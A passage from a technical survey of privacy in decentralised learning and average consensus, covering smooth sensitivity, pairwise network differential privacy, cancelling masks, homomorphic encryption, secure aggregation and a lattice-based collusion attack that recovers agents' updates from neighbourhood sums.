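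Low readings are a problem because the logarithm changes very quickly near zero. Going from 5 to 6 kilowatt-hours raises it by 0.18, while going from 0.01 to 1.01 raises it by 4.6. No finite Δ covers every one-unit change, so the ordinary Laplace mechanism fails. Agents cannot scale the noise to the sensitivity at their own reading, because the amount of noise would then reveal information about that reading. For example, an extremely large noisy value would suggest a reading near zero.

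Smooth sensitivity, which Kobbi Nissim and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise. It considers how sensitive the function is at every other possible reading, but gives less weight to readings further away. The amount of noise then changes only gradually from one reading to the next, so it reveals little. The method provides (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For the logarithm of a reading s, Papachristou and Rahimian calculate the smooth sensitivity as

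2 log(2/δ) / (eεs),

where e is about 2.718. They multiply this by 2/ε to get the noise scale, so halving ε quadruples the noise.

This formula underestimates the effect of decreases. It uses k/s as the upper limit on how much changing a reading by k units can change its logarithm. This limit holds for increases, but a decrease has a larger effect, which grows without limit as the reading approaches zero. The formula therefore does not guarantee the stated privacy for low readings.

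Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0.01, and a household used either 1 or 0.1 kilowatt-hours. These readings are adjacent because they differ by less than one unit. The formula gives a noise scale of 7.8 for the first and 78 for the second. The noisy logarithm then falls between −7.8 and 7.8 with a probability of 63 per cent for the first reading and 9 per cent for the second. Given the second probability, (ε, δ)-differential privacy would limit the first to about 27 per cent, so the formula does not provide it.

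The chosen δ of 0.01 is also high, since the usual advice is to keep it far below 0.001 for the households and 0.0002 for the power stations.

Even with this incomplete protection, household estimates from a single day had large errors at ε = 10, a privacy budget that offers almost no privacy. With new signals every day, the estimates under signal DP converged at ε = 10, but Papachristou and Rahimian concluded that privacy and accuracy could not be reconciled under network DP. A few low readings can make the estimate inaccurate for every household. At ε = 1, a household that used 0.01 kilowatt-hours would by itself add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to the average logarithm, whose true value was 1.67.

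Both methods were still much more accurate than a general-purpose optimisation method by Rizk and colleagues, which Papachristou and Rahimian adapted to the same task. With equal total budgets, their own methods had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller on both datasets. The main reason is that the general method uses the private signals in every round, so agents have to split their budget across all rounds.

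Papachristou and Rahimian reduced the household error further by giving agents different privacy budgets. Their optimal rule sets each budget in proportion to the square root of the agent's sensitivity, up to a personal maximum. Households with low readings have the highest sensitivity, so they get larger budgets and therefore weaker protection. A household that uses a hundredth as much as another could get a budget ten times as large. Because the budgets depend on the readings, an observer who learned a household's budget could infer something about its consumption.

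Defining two readings as adjacent when one is at most twice the other would avoid many of these problems. The logarithm could then change by at most 0.69, whatever the reading, so ordinary Laplace noise would be enough, without smooth sensitivity or δ. At ε = 1, the noise in the average logarithm would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 for the 969 households and 0.014 for the 4,941 power stations. The noise would hide a doubling or halving of consumption, but larger changes would get weaker protection. If a household's use falls from 5 kilowatt-hours to 0.1 when everyone is away, it has halved more than five times, so the effective ε for hiding the absence would be about 5.6.

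## Privacy guarantees that grow with distance in the network

Local differential privacy protects an agent even against an observer who reads every message in the network. An ordinary participant hears only from its neighbours, which in a network of 2,048 agents with 11 neighbours each means about one agent in 186. The local guarantee still holds against this participant, but it may greatly overstate what the participant learns, in which case agents are adding more noise than they need. Reducing that noise could improve accuracy considerably, since the squared error under local differential privacy with n agents is n times what a trusted curator could achieve.

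### A separate loss for each pair of agents

Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022), in *Muffliato*, introduced pairwise network DP to measure this difference. Every ordered pair of agents (u, v) has its own limit, f(u, v), on what v can learn about u. Agent v's view consists of its own data and the messages it receives. For any two inputs that differ only in u's data, the definition requires

D_α(v's view, v's view′) ≤ f(u, v).

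Here D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how easily v could tell the two inputs apart. Ordinary differential privacy limits the likelihood ratio for every output. Rényi divergence averages the ratio raised to a power, and a larger α gives more weight to rare views that reveal a lot. Which agent comes first in the pair matters because a well-connected agent may learn more about a peripheral one than the peripheral one learns about it.

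Suppose u adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a signal that can change by at most Δ. The privacy loss to anyone who reads the noisy signal is αΔ²/(2σ²), which is called the local loss. No observer can cause a larger loss, because every later message is computed from noisy signals.

ε falls more slowly than the Rényi loss, roughly with its square root. With Δ = 1, σ = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the local loss corresponds to an ε of about 0.98, a tenth of that loss to 0.31, and a hundredth to 0.10.

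### Averaging with one-time noise

In Muffliato, each agent adds Gaussian noise to its signal once. The agents then average the noisy signals, using an accelerated rule that combines the results of the last two rounds. The number of rounds they need grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − β), and the remaining squared error is of the order of σ²/n.

Cyffers and colleagues calculate the loss from u to v by adding up the losses from all the messages that v receives:

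f(u, v) = αΔ²/(2σ²) × Σ_t Σ_w (Wᵗ)²_wu / Σ_k (Wᵗ)²_wk.

The first sum is over rounds and the second is over v's neighbours, w. The entry (Wᵗ)_wu is the weight of u's signal in w's message, so its square measures how strongly a change in u's signal affects that message. The denominator is the sum of the squared weights of all agents and measures how much noise the message contains.

On the earlier path of four agents, agent 1 hears only from agent 2. Agent 2's third message gives the four signals weights of 1/3, 1/3, 2/9 and 1/9, so agent 4's share of the sum of the squared weights is 1/23. Agent 4's signal does not affect the first two messages, so under the formula, agent 4's total loss is about 4 per cent of the local loss. For agent 3, which is two links from agent 1, the second and third messages contribute 1/3 and 4/23, for a total loss of about 51 per cent of the local loss.

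These figures are too low. Adding up the losses is valid if every message has its own independent noise, but Muffliato's messages all contain the same noise. Agent 1 can therefore solve for the noisy signals just as it solved for the exact ones. It recovers agent 4's signal plus agent 4's noise, as if agent 4 had sent its noisy signal directly. The true loss for each of agents 2, 3 and 4 is 100 per cent of the local loss.

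Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, prove a formula for the exact loss when messages share Gaussian noise. Applied to Muffliato, it gives

loss from u to v = αΔ²/(2σ²) × (1 − Π_vu),

where Π_vu is the share of uncertainty that remains about u's signal, as Mossel and colleagues defined it, calculated from v's knowledge matrix. A reconstructible agent has Π = 0, so it gets local differential privacy and nothing more, however far away the observer is.

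For one-time Gaussian noise, this shows how privacy guarantees relate to the success of El Mrini and colleagues' attack, a question they left for future work. Mixing dilutes an agent's contribution only if the observer lacks the equations to undo the mixing. Rounding may prevent an observer from solving the equations in practice, but the proofs do not rely on this.

The summed formula can also overestimate the loss. In the star with equal weights, leaf A cannot separate C's noisy reading from D's, so C's true loss is half the local loss. All of the centre's messages after the first are identical, but the formula adds a quarter of the local loss for each. After ten messages, it gives 225 per cent of the local loss, although no loss can exceed 100 per cent.

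### How the network's shape sets the average loss

The error in the pairwise formula does not affect Cyffers and colleagues' result for the average loss. If v receives T_v messages, the average over all n agents is at most

αΔ²/(2σ²) × T_v/n.

This is still true under the exact calculation because all agents' exposures to v add up to the number of independent equations v holds, and each message gives v at most one. A good network therefore lets agents reach the average after receiving few messages.

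Expander graphs protect privacy well because each agent has few neighbours, but the links spread so widely that information still reaches everyone quickly. On a ring, agents also have few neighbours, but learning takes so many rounds that an observer collects enough equations to expose everyone. If all agents are neighbours, one round is enough to reach the average, but each agent receives everyone's noisy signal directly.

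The table compares networks of 10,000 agents that add enough noise to have the same average loss. It gives their squared error as a multiple of a trusted curator's, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the last column, only two agents communicate at a time.

| Network | All agents communicate each round | Two agents at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Expander | 1 | 1 |
| Square grid with joined edges | 200 | 10,000 |
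| Everyone linked to everyone | 10,000 | 1 |
| Ring | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Any network, local differential privacy | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Cyffers and colleagues acknowledge that an average is not a proper privacy guarantee, since it can be low even when a few agents get no extra protection. One of their test networks, a hypercube with 2,048 agents, shows how uneven the losses can be. After 12 messages from each neighbour, an observer has the same equations as it would under Bayesian learning, so the earlier formula for Π applies.

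| Distance from the observer | Share of the local loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 or 9 | 20% |
| 3 or 8 | 6.7% |
| 4 or 7 | 3.3% |
| 5 or 6 | 2.4% |
| 10 or 11 | 100% |

The average is about 5 per cent, so most agents are well protected. However, the 12 agents furthest from the observer are no better protected than its neighbours.

Less regular networks can also protect most agents if averaging stops early enough. With 11 neighbours and 19 rounds, an observer receives 209 messages about 2,047 other agents. Even if every message supplies a new equation, the average loss is about a tenth of the local loss. If the agents continued for 200 rounds, the observer could have enough equations to recover every noisy signal.

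Hiding the network gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose each pair of agents is linked at random with the same probability, and each agent knows only its own neighbours. An observer cannot tell the other agents apart, so they all have the same low privacy loss. Cyffers and colleagues show that, if the noise is large enough, this loss is at most 2Td/(n − d) times the local loss after T rounds, where n is the number of agents and d is the number of neighbours the observer has. With 2,000 agents, 15 neighbours and 10 rounds, this is about 15 per cent. The observer's direct neighbours still face the full local loss.

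### What the experiments found

Cyffers and colleagues tested four kinds of network with 2,048 agents. The hypercube and random networks had similar trade-offs between privacy and accuracy, though privacy losses varied much more between pairs of agents in the random networks. A grid did worse because it mixes slowly. The fourth network linked agents who were physically close, as Bluetooth does. In that network, the straight-line distance between two agents predicted the privacy loss better than the number of links between them.

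They also used ten Facebook friendship networks. For a randomly chosen user, the calculated privacy loss was close to the local loss only among direct neighbours, and was very small for people in other communities. All these figures come from the summed formula, so they may be too low for individual pairs. Judging by El Mrini and colleagues' attack on the same kind of network, most people in an observer's own community would get only local protection, but people in other communities would probably still be better protected.

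Another test with 1,000 agents made some of them unavailable in each round and drew a new random network among the rest. The calculated loss was 0.017 when everyone took part, 0.018 with 10 per cent of agents missing, 0.015 with half missing and 0.014 with 90 per cent missing. The standard deviations were 0.006 to 0.007, so these differences are too small to mean much. Averaging took longer when more agents were missing.

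Cyffers and colleagues trained a logistic regression on housing data, with 2,000 or 4,000 agents and a new random network after each gradient step. Changing the network spread the privacy losses more evenly, because no agent remained an observer's neighbour for long. The calculated privacy loss was below the local loss for every agent, and the gain was larger with 4,000 agents. Accuracy was similar to training on a trusted server with the same amount of noise.

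### Why fresh noise makes distance more useful

Agents who train a model add new noise to every update, so an observer faces new unknowns in every round and can no longer solve for all the noise.

For example, suppose three agents are on a line, with weights of 1/3 on each link, and each adds independent noise of the same size to every update. Agent 1 receives two messages from agent 2. It subtracts the contributions of the first message and of its own message from the second, which leaves agent 2's new noisy update plus one third of agent 3's first noisy update. Agent 3's update contributes only a tenth of the noise in this remainder, so the privacy loss for that update is a tenth of the local loss. With one-time noise, nothing would mask agent 3's noisy signal, so the loss would be the full local loss.

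Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They write everything an observer sees as

AG + BZ,

where G lists every agent's update in every round and Z lists all the noise. The matrices A and B contain the weights of the updates and the noise in each message. If the observer already knows some updates or noise values, the method takes this into account. It then looks for a matrix C such that A = BC. Together, B and C determine how far a change in one agent's data can stand out from the noise, taking into account that different messages contain some of the same noise.

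The researchers compared this method with the 2022 accounting on four networks: random networks of 100 agents, a Facebook network of 148 people, 271 linked servers of the video platform PeerTube, and the 15 Florentine families. The algorithm and its noise stayed the same, so only the calculated loss changed. For agents up to two links apart, the older method gave no improvement over local differential privacy, while the new one reduced the loss by a factor of up to 10. For agents three or more links apart, the new loss was at least 100 times smaller. Using the earlier conversion, these reductions lower ε by factors of roughly 3 and 10.

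Even an observer's direct neighbours can gain some protection during training. A neighbour's first message contains only its own noise, but later messages also contain noise from agents that cannot send messages directly to the observer.

Koskela and Kulkarni tighten the calculation further. Bellet and colleagues' bound adds up the absolute values of all the interactions between rounds, even where some would cancel. Koskela and Kulkarni's upper and lower bounds differ by only a few per cent in realistic tests, leaving little room for improvement in these cases.

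They also ask when one observer learns no more than it would from a trusted server that published only noisy averages. With a server, the noise of all n agents hides each update, so the privacy loss per round is 1/n of the local loss. They derive a condition on the weights under which the loss in a network grows at the same rate as with a server. In simulations with 50 agents, every sampled pair met the condition once the random networks were sufficiently well connected.

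Nearby agents on a ring fail the condition. In a large ring with equal weights, this applies to any two agents less than about 17 per cent of the way round from each other. In a ring of 100 agents, for example, each agent fails the condition with everyone up to 16 links away on either side.

Koskela and Kulkarni then trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 50 agents. At ε = 2, even a sparse network was about as accurate as a trusted server. At ε = 0.3, the sparse network was less accurate than the server. The privacy guarantee protects against an observer who reads a single agent's messages. All agents had similar data in the test.

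The theory behind both methods has a gap. Koskela and Kulkarni restrict Bellet and colleagues' theorem to updates that depend only on the data and on messages the observer has seen. In ordinary training, an agent calculates its gradient from its current parameters, which a distant observer usually cannot see. The lower privacy losses for partial observers therefore lack a complete proof for standard decentralised gradient descent.

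Bellet and colleagues also use their method to design better noise. In their algorithm, MAFALDA-SGD, each agent correlates its noise over time so that later noise partly cancels the effect of earlier noise on the model. Agents do not have to coordinate their noise or trust one another, and the guarantee holds against an observer who reads every message. On a housing dataset, the algorithm reduced prediction error by an average of 31 per cent late in training at a given ε. It could also reach a given error with half the ε.

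### Sending a model on a random walk

Agents can pass a single model around instead of all updating at once. The agent that holds the model updates it with its own data, adds noise and sends it to a randomly chosen neighbour. An observer sees the model only when it arrives, by which time several other agents may have added noise.

Suppose 100 agents are all linked to one another and their updates add up. After u updates the model, there is a 1 in 99 chance that the model goes straight to v, who then sees the update with only u's noise. Otherwise, each agent the model visits before v adds more noise. If k agents have added noise by the time v receives the model, the privacy loss from u's update is 1/k of the local loss. Averaged over the possible routes, it is about 5 per cent of the local loss.

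Li, Su and colleagues (2025) analyse this method on general networks in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*. They first bound what an observer learns each time the model arrives, then how often it is likely to arrive. Their version lets an agent make several updates before passing the model on, which helps privacy because nobody else sees the intermediate results.

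Li and colleagues use f-differential privacy, which models an observer trying to decide which of two datasets the agents used. For each false-alarm rate, it sets a minimum rate at which the observer must miss real differences. Keeping the whole curve of these minimum rates loses less information than summarising each step by a Rényi divergence. In their experiments, this consistently gave lower values of ε for the same noise, so agents could add less noise and train a more accurate model. The main drawback of a random walk is that it is slow, because only one agent works at a time.

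### How collusion shortens distances

A coalition is as far from an agent as its nearest member is. If any member is a neighbour, the agent gets only local protection during averaging. Members also pool their equations, which can expose agents far from all of them. In the hypercube of 2,048 agents, each member has at most 112 independent equations, including its own signal, so a coalition needs at least 19 members to recover every noisy signal. To hear from every agent directly, it would need at least 171 members, because each covers only itself and its 11 neighbours.

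Changing the network during training helps protect privacy. Cyffers and colleagues consider agents that draw new random links for each gradient step. With 2,000 agents who have about eight neighbours each, a coalition of ten colluding agents has roughly a 4 per cent chance of including one of a given agent's neighbours in any step. On a fixed network, an agent with a colluding neighbour would be exposed in every step.

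### Choosing accuracy by social distance

In all these methods, the protection at a given distance is a by-product of how agents learn. Fragkiskos Koufogiannis and George Pappas instead propose releasing a person's data less accurately as social distance grows, so that friends get a more precise answer than strangers.

The answers need to share noise, with each less accurate answer made by adding more noise to a more accurate one. Adding independent noise to each answer would be simplest, but a group of strangers could then average their answers to remove much of it.

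Suppose household C wants ε = 1 for friends and ε = 0.5 for friends of friends, with a permitted change of one kilowatt-hour. It adds Laplace noise with scale 1 to its reading and gives this first version to its friends. To make the second version, it leaves the first unchanged with probability ¼ and otherwise adds new Laplace noise with scale 2 to it. The total noise in the second version then has exactly a Laplace distribution with scale 2, as ε = 0.5 requires. C gives the same second version to all its friends of friends.

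Someone who obtains both versions learns no more than the first version reveals, because C made the second from the first without using the reading again. A coalition therefore learns only what its best-informed member already knew. C still has to trust its friends, since any of them could pass the more accurate version to a stranger.

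## Masks that cancel, secure aggregation and encryption

Independent noise never fully disappears from the final average. Agents can keep the average exact by adding random numbers that cancel one another out.

### Masks shared by pairs of agents

Suppose A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 10. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one member adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own.

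| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 7 | 10 | 21 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +1 | −1 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | +2 | | −2 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Masked value | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |

The agents then average the masked values as usual and get 7, the true average. If C is curious, it can remove its own masks from A's 7 and B's 9, which leaves 5 and 6. This tells it that A and B hold 11 between them, which it could already work out from the average and its own value. It cannot tell whether they hold 4 and 7 or 5 and 6, because if they held 5 and 6, a mask of 0 between them would have produced the same messages.

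If A and B shared no mask, A's only mask would be the one it shares with C. C could then subtract this mask and read A's value.

Masks of limited size leak some information. If a mask lies between −10 and 10, a masked value of 19 means that the true value is at least 9. *Information-Theoretic Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus* (Gupta, Katz and Chopra, 2018) avoids this by calculating with remainders. In its example, three agents hold 4, 7 and 3, add their masks, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 30. The masked values are 26, 28 and 20. They add up to 74, which leaves a remainder of 14, the true sum. Each masked value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 29, whatever the agent's true value. The method works for whole numbers as long as the divisor exceeds the largest possible total. *Statistical Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus on Bounded Real Inputs*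 (Gupta, Katz and Chopra, 2019) extends it to real numbers within known limits.

The masks require only that neighbours exchange one random number in each direction over a private link before averaging begins. They can then use any averaging method and leave their messages unencrypted, because the privacy proof holds even if colluders see every masked value. General cryptographic methods offer similar protection, but on networks with missing links they need many more messages, and every agent must know the whole network.

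### When colluders cut the network apart

Gupta and colleagues prove that colluders learn only the total of the honest agents' values if the colluders do not form a vertex cut, a set of agents whose removal splits the network. Any two honest agents are then joined by a path of honest agents, and the colluders cannot see the masks along it. One of the two could hold one unit more and the other one unit less, and different masks along that path would produce the same messages.

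If the colluders split the honest agents into disconnected groups, they learn the total for each group. In one example, agents 3, 5 and 10 collude in a network of ten. This leaves agents 1 and 2 in one group, agents 6 to 9 in another, and agent 4 on its own, so the colluders learn agent 4's exact value.

The paper sometimes describes the condition as every honest agent having an honest neighbour. That is weaker, because it ensures that no honest agent is alone but still allows small groups, whose totals can reveal individual values. For example, if values run from 0 to 9 and the total for agents 1 and 2 is 18, both must hold 9.

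How much collusion a network can withstand depends on its shape. On the ring of four households, no single observer can disconnect the others from one another, but B and D together can isolate A and C. In a star, the centre alone can read every leaf's value. In the earlier hypercube of 2,048 agents, the masks protect everyone against any ten colluders, but an agent's 11 neighbours could isolate it.

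Ye, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Average Consensus*, note that an agent has no protection if all its neighbours collude. This holds for every method that computes the average exactly. Suppose household C could have sent and received the same messages with a reading of either 4 or 5. The other households would compute the same average in both cases, which would be wrong in at least one. The messages must therefore determine C's reading.

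The same reasoning applies to the total of any group that colluders cut off, so pairwise masks reveal no more than any exact method must. It also applies to an outsider who reads every message, unless the agents share secrets, such as pairwise masks, that the outsider cannot read.

### Noise that each agent cancels itself

Agents can also cancel their own noise without agreeing on masks. In *Privacy-Preserved Average Consensus Algorithms with Edge-based Additive Perturbations*, each agent sends a differently masked value to each neighbour in the first round and adjusts its own estimate to compensate. On the ring, B might send 18 to A and 2 to C instead of its true value of 12. With a weight of ¼ on each link, this raises A's next estimate by 1.5 and lowers C's by 2.5, so B adds 1 to its own. The sum stays at 44, and B sends its true estimates from the next round on.

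Manitara and Hadjicostis, in *Privacy-Preserving Asymptotic Average Consensus* (2013), spread the noise over several rounds. Each agent adds random offsets to its estimates until a secret round of its choice, when it adds a final offset that brings the total to zero. Household C, with a reading of 4, might add offsets of +5, −8 and finally +3. It then follows the ordinary rule, and the households still agree on the exact average.

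An observer that hears C and all its neighbours can recover C's reading. It can calculate what C's next estimate would be without an offset, and any difference from the estimate C sends is the offset. C's first message is 9 and its later offsets add up to −5, so its reading must be 4. If the observer cannot hear one of C's neighbours, it cannot tell C's offsets from that neighbour's influence.

Manitara and Hadjicostis prove that an agent's value is safe from an observer if the agent has a neighbour whose every route to the observer passes through agents who also use offsets. This condition is not necessary, and they give an example of a network that protects its agents without meeting it. They also warn that colluders may learn the sum of several agents' values.

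Yilin Mo and Richard Murray, in *Privacy Preserving Average Consensus*, use noise that never stops but keeps shrinking. In the form that Gogineni, Moradi and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Aware Distributed Learning*, give, the noise in round m is

φᵐν_m − φᵐ⁻¹ν_(m−1),

where the ν are independent Gaussian numbers and φ lies between 0 and 1. The first round's noise is simply ν₀. If φ is ½ and the first three draws are 4, −2 and 6, the agent adds 4, −5 and 2.5. The running total is 4, then −1, then 1.5. It always equals the latest draw multiplied by φᵐ, so it fades to zero and the agents converge on the exact average.

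Mo and Murray's condition is similar. As Tallapragada and colleagues summarise it, an agent stays protected unless the observer hears both that agent and all its neighbours. Protection means that even the observer's best estimate of the signal has some variance, which could be small. *Privacy-Preserving Average Consensus* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2019) also finds that cancelling noise fails against an agent who has all the information its target uses.

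Extra links can therefore expose agents who cancel their own noise over time. On the ring, a curious A does not receive C's messages, so the offsets protect everyone. If A and C are also linked, A receives every message and can work out the other three agents' readings. Pairwise masks would still protect those readings, because B, C and D would stay connected without A.

Rizk, Vlaski and Sayed train shared models with graph-homomorphic noise, which is matched to the network's weights so that it cancels when agents combine their messages. Gogineni and colleagues describe noise of this kind that cancels within each neighbourhood. On the ring, B and D could add +8 and −8 to their messages to A. Both messages have a weight of ¼, so the noise cancels in A's new estimate. The cancellation improves accuracy during training, but A still learns the exact sum of its neighbours' values.

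Another approach, state decomposition, splits each agent's state into a public part and a private part that acts as a hidden neighbour. Household C, for example, doubles its reading of 4 and splits the result into a public part, say 11, and a private part, −3. It exchanges only the public part with its neighbours and mixes the two parts internally. Both parts converge to the average.

The split has to be unpredictable. To simplify their mathematics, Gogineni and colleagues suggest making the private part a random fraction of the signal, between 0 and 1. The public part is then between one and two times the signal. Without the noise they also add, a first message of 6 would show that the signal was between 3 and 6. Their agents can reduce communication by sending only some entries of a vector in each round, but this weakens privacy.

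### Private push-sum

Push-sum is an averaging method that also works when some links carry messages in only one direction. Each agent holds a value and a counter, which starts at 1. In every round it divides both among itself and its neighbours, then adds up what it receives. The totals across all agents never change, so each agent's value divided by its counter converges to the average of the starting values.

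If household C sends B 30 per cent of its value and of its counter, B receives 1.2 and 0.3. B can then divide 1.2 by 0.3 to get C's reading, 4. To prevent this, the private version uses separate random percentages for the value and the counter in the first few rounds. If C sends 30 per cent of its value but 60 per cent of its counter, the same division gives 2, and B cannot determine C's reading from that result.

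*Privacy-Preserving Push-sum Average Consensus via State Decomposition* (2020) points out that random percentages do not stop an outside eavesdropper, because someone who reads every link can add up everything that enters and leaves C. The paper reports that state decomposition stops such an eavesdropper while keeping the average exact. By the earlier argument, this can hold against an eavesdropper who reads every message only if agents also share information that the eavesdropper cannot read.

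Bayram, Belabbas and Başar (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning*, use private push-sum to train a shared model. Each agent holds one data point, and the model learns the points one at a time. For each new point, every agent whose point the model has already learned adjusts the update so that it doesn't change the model's output for that agent's point. These agents average their adjusted updates through private push-sum, then repeat both steps until the update preserves the model's outputs for all their points.

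If an agent has at least two neighbours and nobody colludes, no other single agent can determine its adjusted update or even narrow it to a finite range. Bayram and colleagues suggest that an agent with only one neighbour invent a second agent with a similar data point and the same label. This formally meets the two-neighbour condition but may offer little protection. The real neighbour can track everything that enters and leaves the pair and learn the sum of their starting values. Since the two data points are similar, half of that sum is probably close to the real agent's value.

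The agent whose point the model is learning adds Gaussian noise to its gradients for differential privacy. Bayram and colleagues designed the updates to withstand this noise, which made the model more accurate than ordinary noisy training at the same ε. They tested ε values of 1, 2 and 3, but each covers only one update, and learning a point takes about 1,000. By the paper's own rule, the total ε is about 1,000 to 3,000. Tighter accounting would reduce the total for ε = 1 to roughly 50 (with δ = 10⁻⁵), which still offers almost no protection.

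### Combining masks with a little noise

The impossibility proof by Tallapragada and colleagues shows that none of these exact methods can make the agents' values differentially private. They also note that exact cryptographic methods protect only against a limited number of colluders, whereas differential privacy holds against any coalition.

Agents can add both pairwise masks and a small amount of independent noise. Suppose that without masks, each of 100 agents would need Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to protect its value. The error in the average would then be s/10. With masks, colluders see only the honest agents' total, so the honest agents' combined noise only needs standard deviation s. If everyone is honest, each agent's noise needs standard deviation s/10, and the error falls to s/100, the same as with a trusted curator.

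Colluders know their own noise and can subtract it. If 50 agents might collude, the other 50 must supply all the required noise, so each agent adds about 0.14s. The error is then about s/70, still about a seventh of the error without masks.

Sabater, Bellet and Ramon developed a protocol of this kind for averaging, and Allouah and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to training. The honest agents still need to stay connected to each other. If colluders isolate one of them, they can remove all its masks and leave it with about a tenth of the noise it would need on its own.

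### Averaging encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets agents calculate with numbers they cannot read. With the Paillier system, anyone can add two encrypted numbers or multiply one by a number they know, but only the owner of the key can decrypt the result. Ruan and colleagues use such a system to compute an average without a central server or any other third party.

Suppose A's estimate is 20 and B's is 12, and each chooses a secret factor, 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. A encrypts −20 with its own key and sends it to B. Without decrypting it, B adds 12, multiplies the result by 0.5 and sends it back. A decrypts the result to get −4, multiplies it by 0.4 and lowers its estimate by 1.6. The same exchange in the other direction raises B's estimate by 1.6, so their sum stays the same. In practice, agents scale their values to whole numbers because the encryption works only on whole numbers.

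A never sees B's value, but it learns that B's value is lower than its own. If A knows that B's factor is below 1, it also knows that B holds less than 16. Agents therefore need new random factors in every round.

*Privary Preserving Distributed Average Consensus via Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) gives a method for networks with one-way links, where agents start with whole numbers.

Researchers disagree about what encryption protects against. Gogineni and colleagues write that it stops outsiders but not honest-but-curious participants. That is true if agents encrypt only their links, since the recipient decrypts each message. Gupta and colleagues say Paillier-based protocols can protect agents from curious participants about as well as pairwise masks do. The exchange between A and B supports this. But unlike masks, encryption fails against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

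Encryption also requires sending much more data than pairwise masks, which need private links only once. With a 2,048-bit Paillier key, each encrypted number takes up 512 bytes instead of the usual 8. The exchange above uses four encrypted messages per link in every round, while ordinary averaging uses two unencrypted ones, so encryption multiplies the data sent by 128.

### Secure aggregation among neighbours

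Masks that cancel only across the whole network are awkward for training because the agents' models contain leftover noise until the masks have mixed, and every new update needs new masks. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation within each neighbourhood. Every agent acts as a server for its neighbours and learns the weighted sum of their models but not the separate models.

In the simplest version, each pair of A's neighbours shares a mask that cancels in the sum A receives. With ten neighbours, that sum needs 45 masks. If every agent has ten neighbours, each agent contributes to ten sums and shares nine masks in each, or 90 masks per round. If a neighbour drops out after the others have added their masks, some masks no longer cancel, and the others have to help remove them.

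Even if each sum is perfectly secure, several sums together can reveal an individual reading. If two colluding agents in the ring receive secure sums, one showing that the readings of B, C and D add up to 24 and the other that those of B and D add up to 20, they can work out that C's reading must be 4. Pasquini and colleagues had already pointed out this weakness. A single sum also reveals a member's reading if all the other members collude, as an exact average does.

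Repeated sums can also reveal individual members' values. Suppose A has three neighbours, B, C and D, whose values stay the same, and each round it receives the sum from whichever two are available. Over three rounds it learns that B and C together hold 16, C and D hold 12, and B and D hold 20. Half the sum of these figures is 24, the total for all three neighbours, so B holds 12, C holds 4 and D holds 8. Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2025) criticise earlier work for assuming that a protocol that protects one sum also protects a series of them.

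### Recovering updates from hidden sums

These attacks require the observers to know who contributed to each sum and with what weight. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu et al., security conference, November 2026) shows that colluders can sometimes work this out from the sums themselves.

Suppose four colluders receive sums from three honest agents. For one model parameter, the honest agents hold 4, 7 and 10, and the colluders are left with 11, 17, 14 and 21 after subtracting their own contributions. They notice that the first three sums add up to twice the fourth for every parameter in the model.

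If each honest agent contributes to a sum either once or not at all, this pattern implies that every honest agent is in the fourth sum and in exactly two of the other three. There are three such pairs, one for each honest agent, so each of the three sums leaves out a different agent. The values left out are 21 − 11 = 10, 21 − 17 = 4 and 21 − 14 = 7. The colluders therefore recover all three values, though they may not know which agent holds which.

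With unequal weights, the colluders multiply everything by a common denominator to turn the weights into small whole numbers. They then look for whole-number combinations of their sums that cancel for every parameter, like the one above. Many sets of numbers fit all these combinations, but the true weights are usually among the smallest. Lattice reduction, a standard tool for breaking codes, finds such small solutions.

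Yu and colleagues tested the attack on random networks, running 100 trials for each setting. Each candidate is a possible list of one honest agent's weights in the colluders' sums.

| Agents | Links | Share of agents colluding | Trials in which the candidates included all true weights | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60% | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 20 | 70% | 92% | 88 |
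| 10 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 40 | 70% | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 40 | 80% | 97% | 328 |

These percentages overstate how often the attack would fully succeed, because the researchers chose networks that the attack had a chance of solving, and the colluders still had to find the right combination of candidates. Knowing who their neighbours were, or at least how many they had, helped them rule out many combinations. When seven of the ten agents colluded, they often found a single correct answer.

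Some wrong combinations also revealed private data. Yu and colleagues used gradient inversion to reconstruct training data from the recovered updates, and several wrong combinations produced images that closely resembled the originals. In a test on text, one reproduced a tweet word for word.

The attack requires at least as many independent sums as there are honest agents to separate, so the colluders usually have to make up about half the network or more. Sparse, irregular networks help because the colluders' sums then involve different agents. If every agent is linked to every other with equal weights, all colluders receive the same sum and learn nothing more by pooling their information. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of honest agents, so the attack works best when the colluders can divide the problem into small groups.

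The colluders can recover exact updates only in the first round, when all agents start from the same known parameters. In later rounds they can recover an agent's new parameters but not its update, because they don't know its previous parameters. One round can still be enough to reconstruct training data.

Rounding offers some protection. With numbers rounded to four decimal places, the attack found only half the true weights on all three datasets. With eight decimal places and enough parameters, it worked as well as with exact numbers.

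The protection that noise gives depends on where agents add it. If each agent adds noise to its update before the secure sum, the attack still separates the updates, leaving only the noise in each one to protect the data. Noise added to the sum itself disrupts the relations between sums. The original attack then found none of the true weights, and a version designed to tolerate noise found 25 to 50 per cent, too few to separate the updates. The agent who receives the sum may be one of the colluders, so its neighbours would have to add this noise before that agent sees the result.

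## Exchanging beliefs about competing hypotheses

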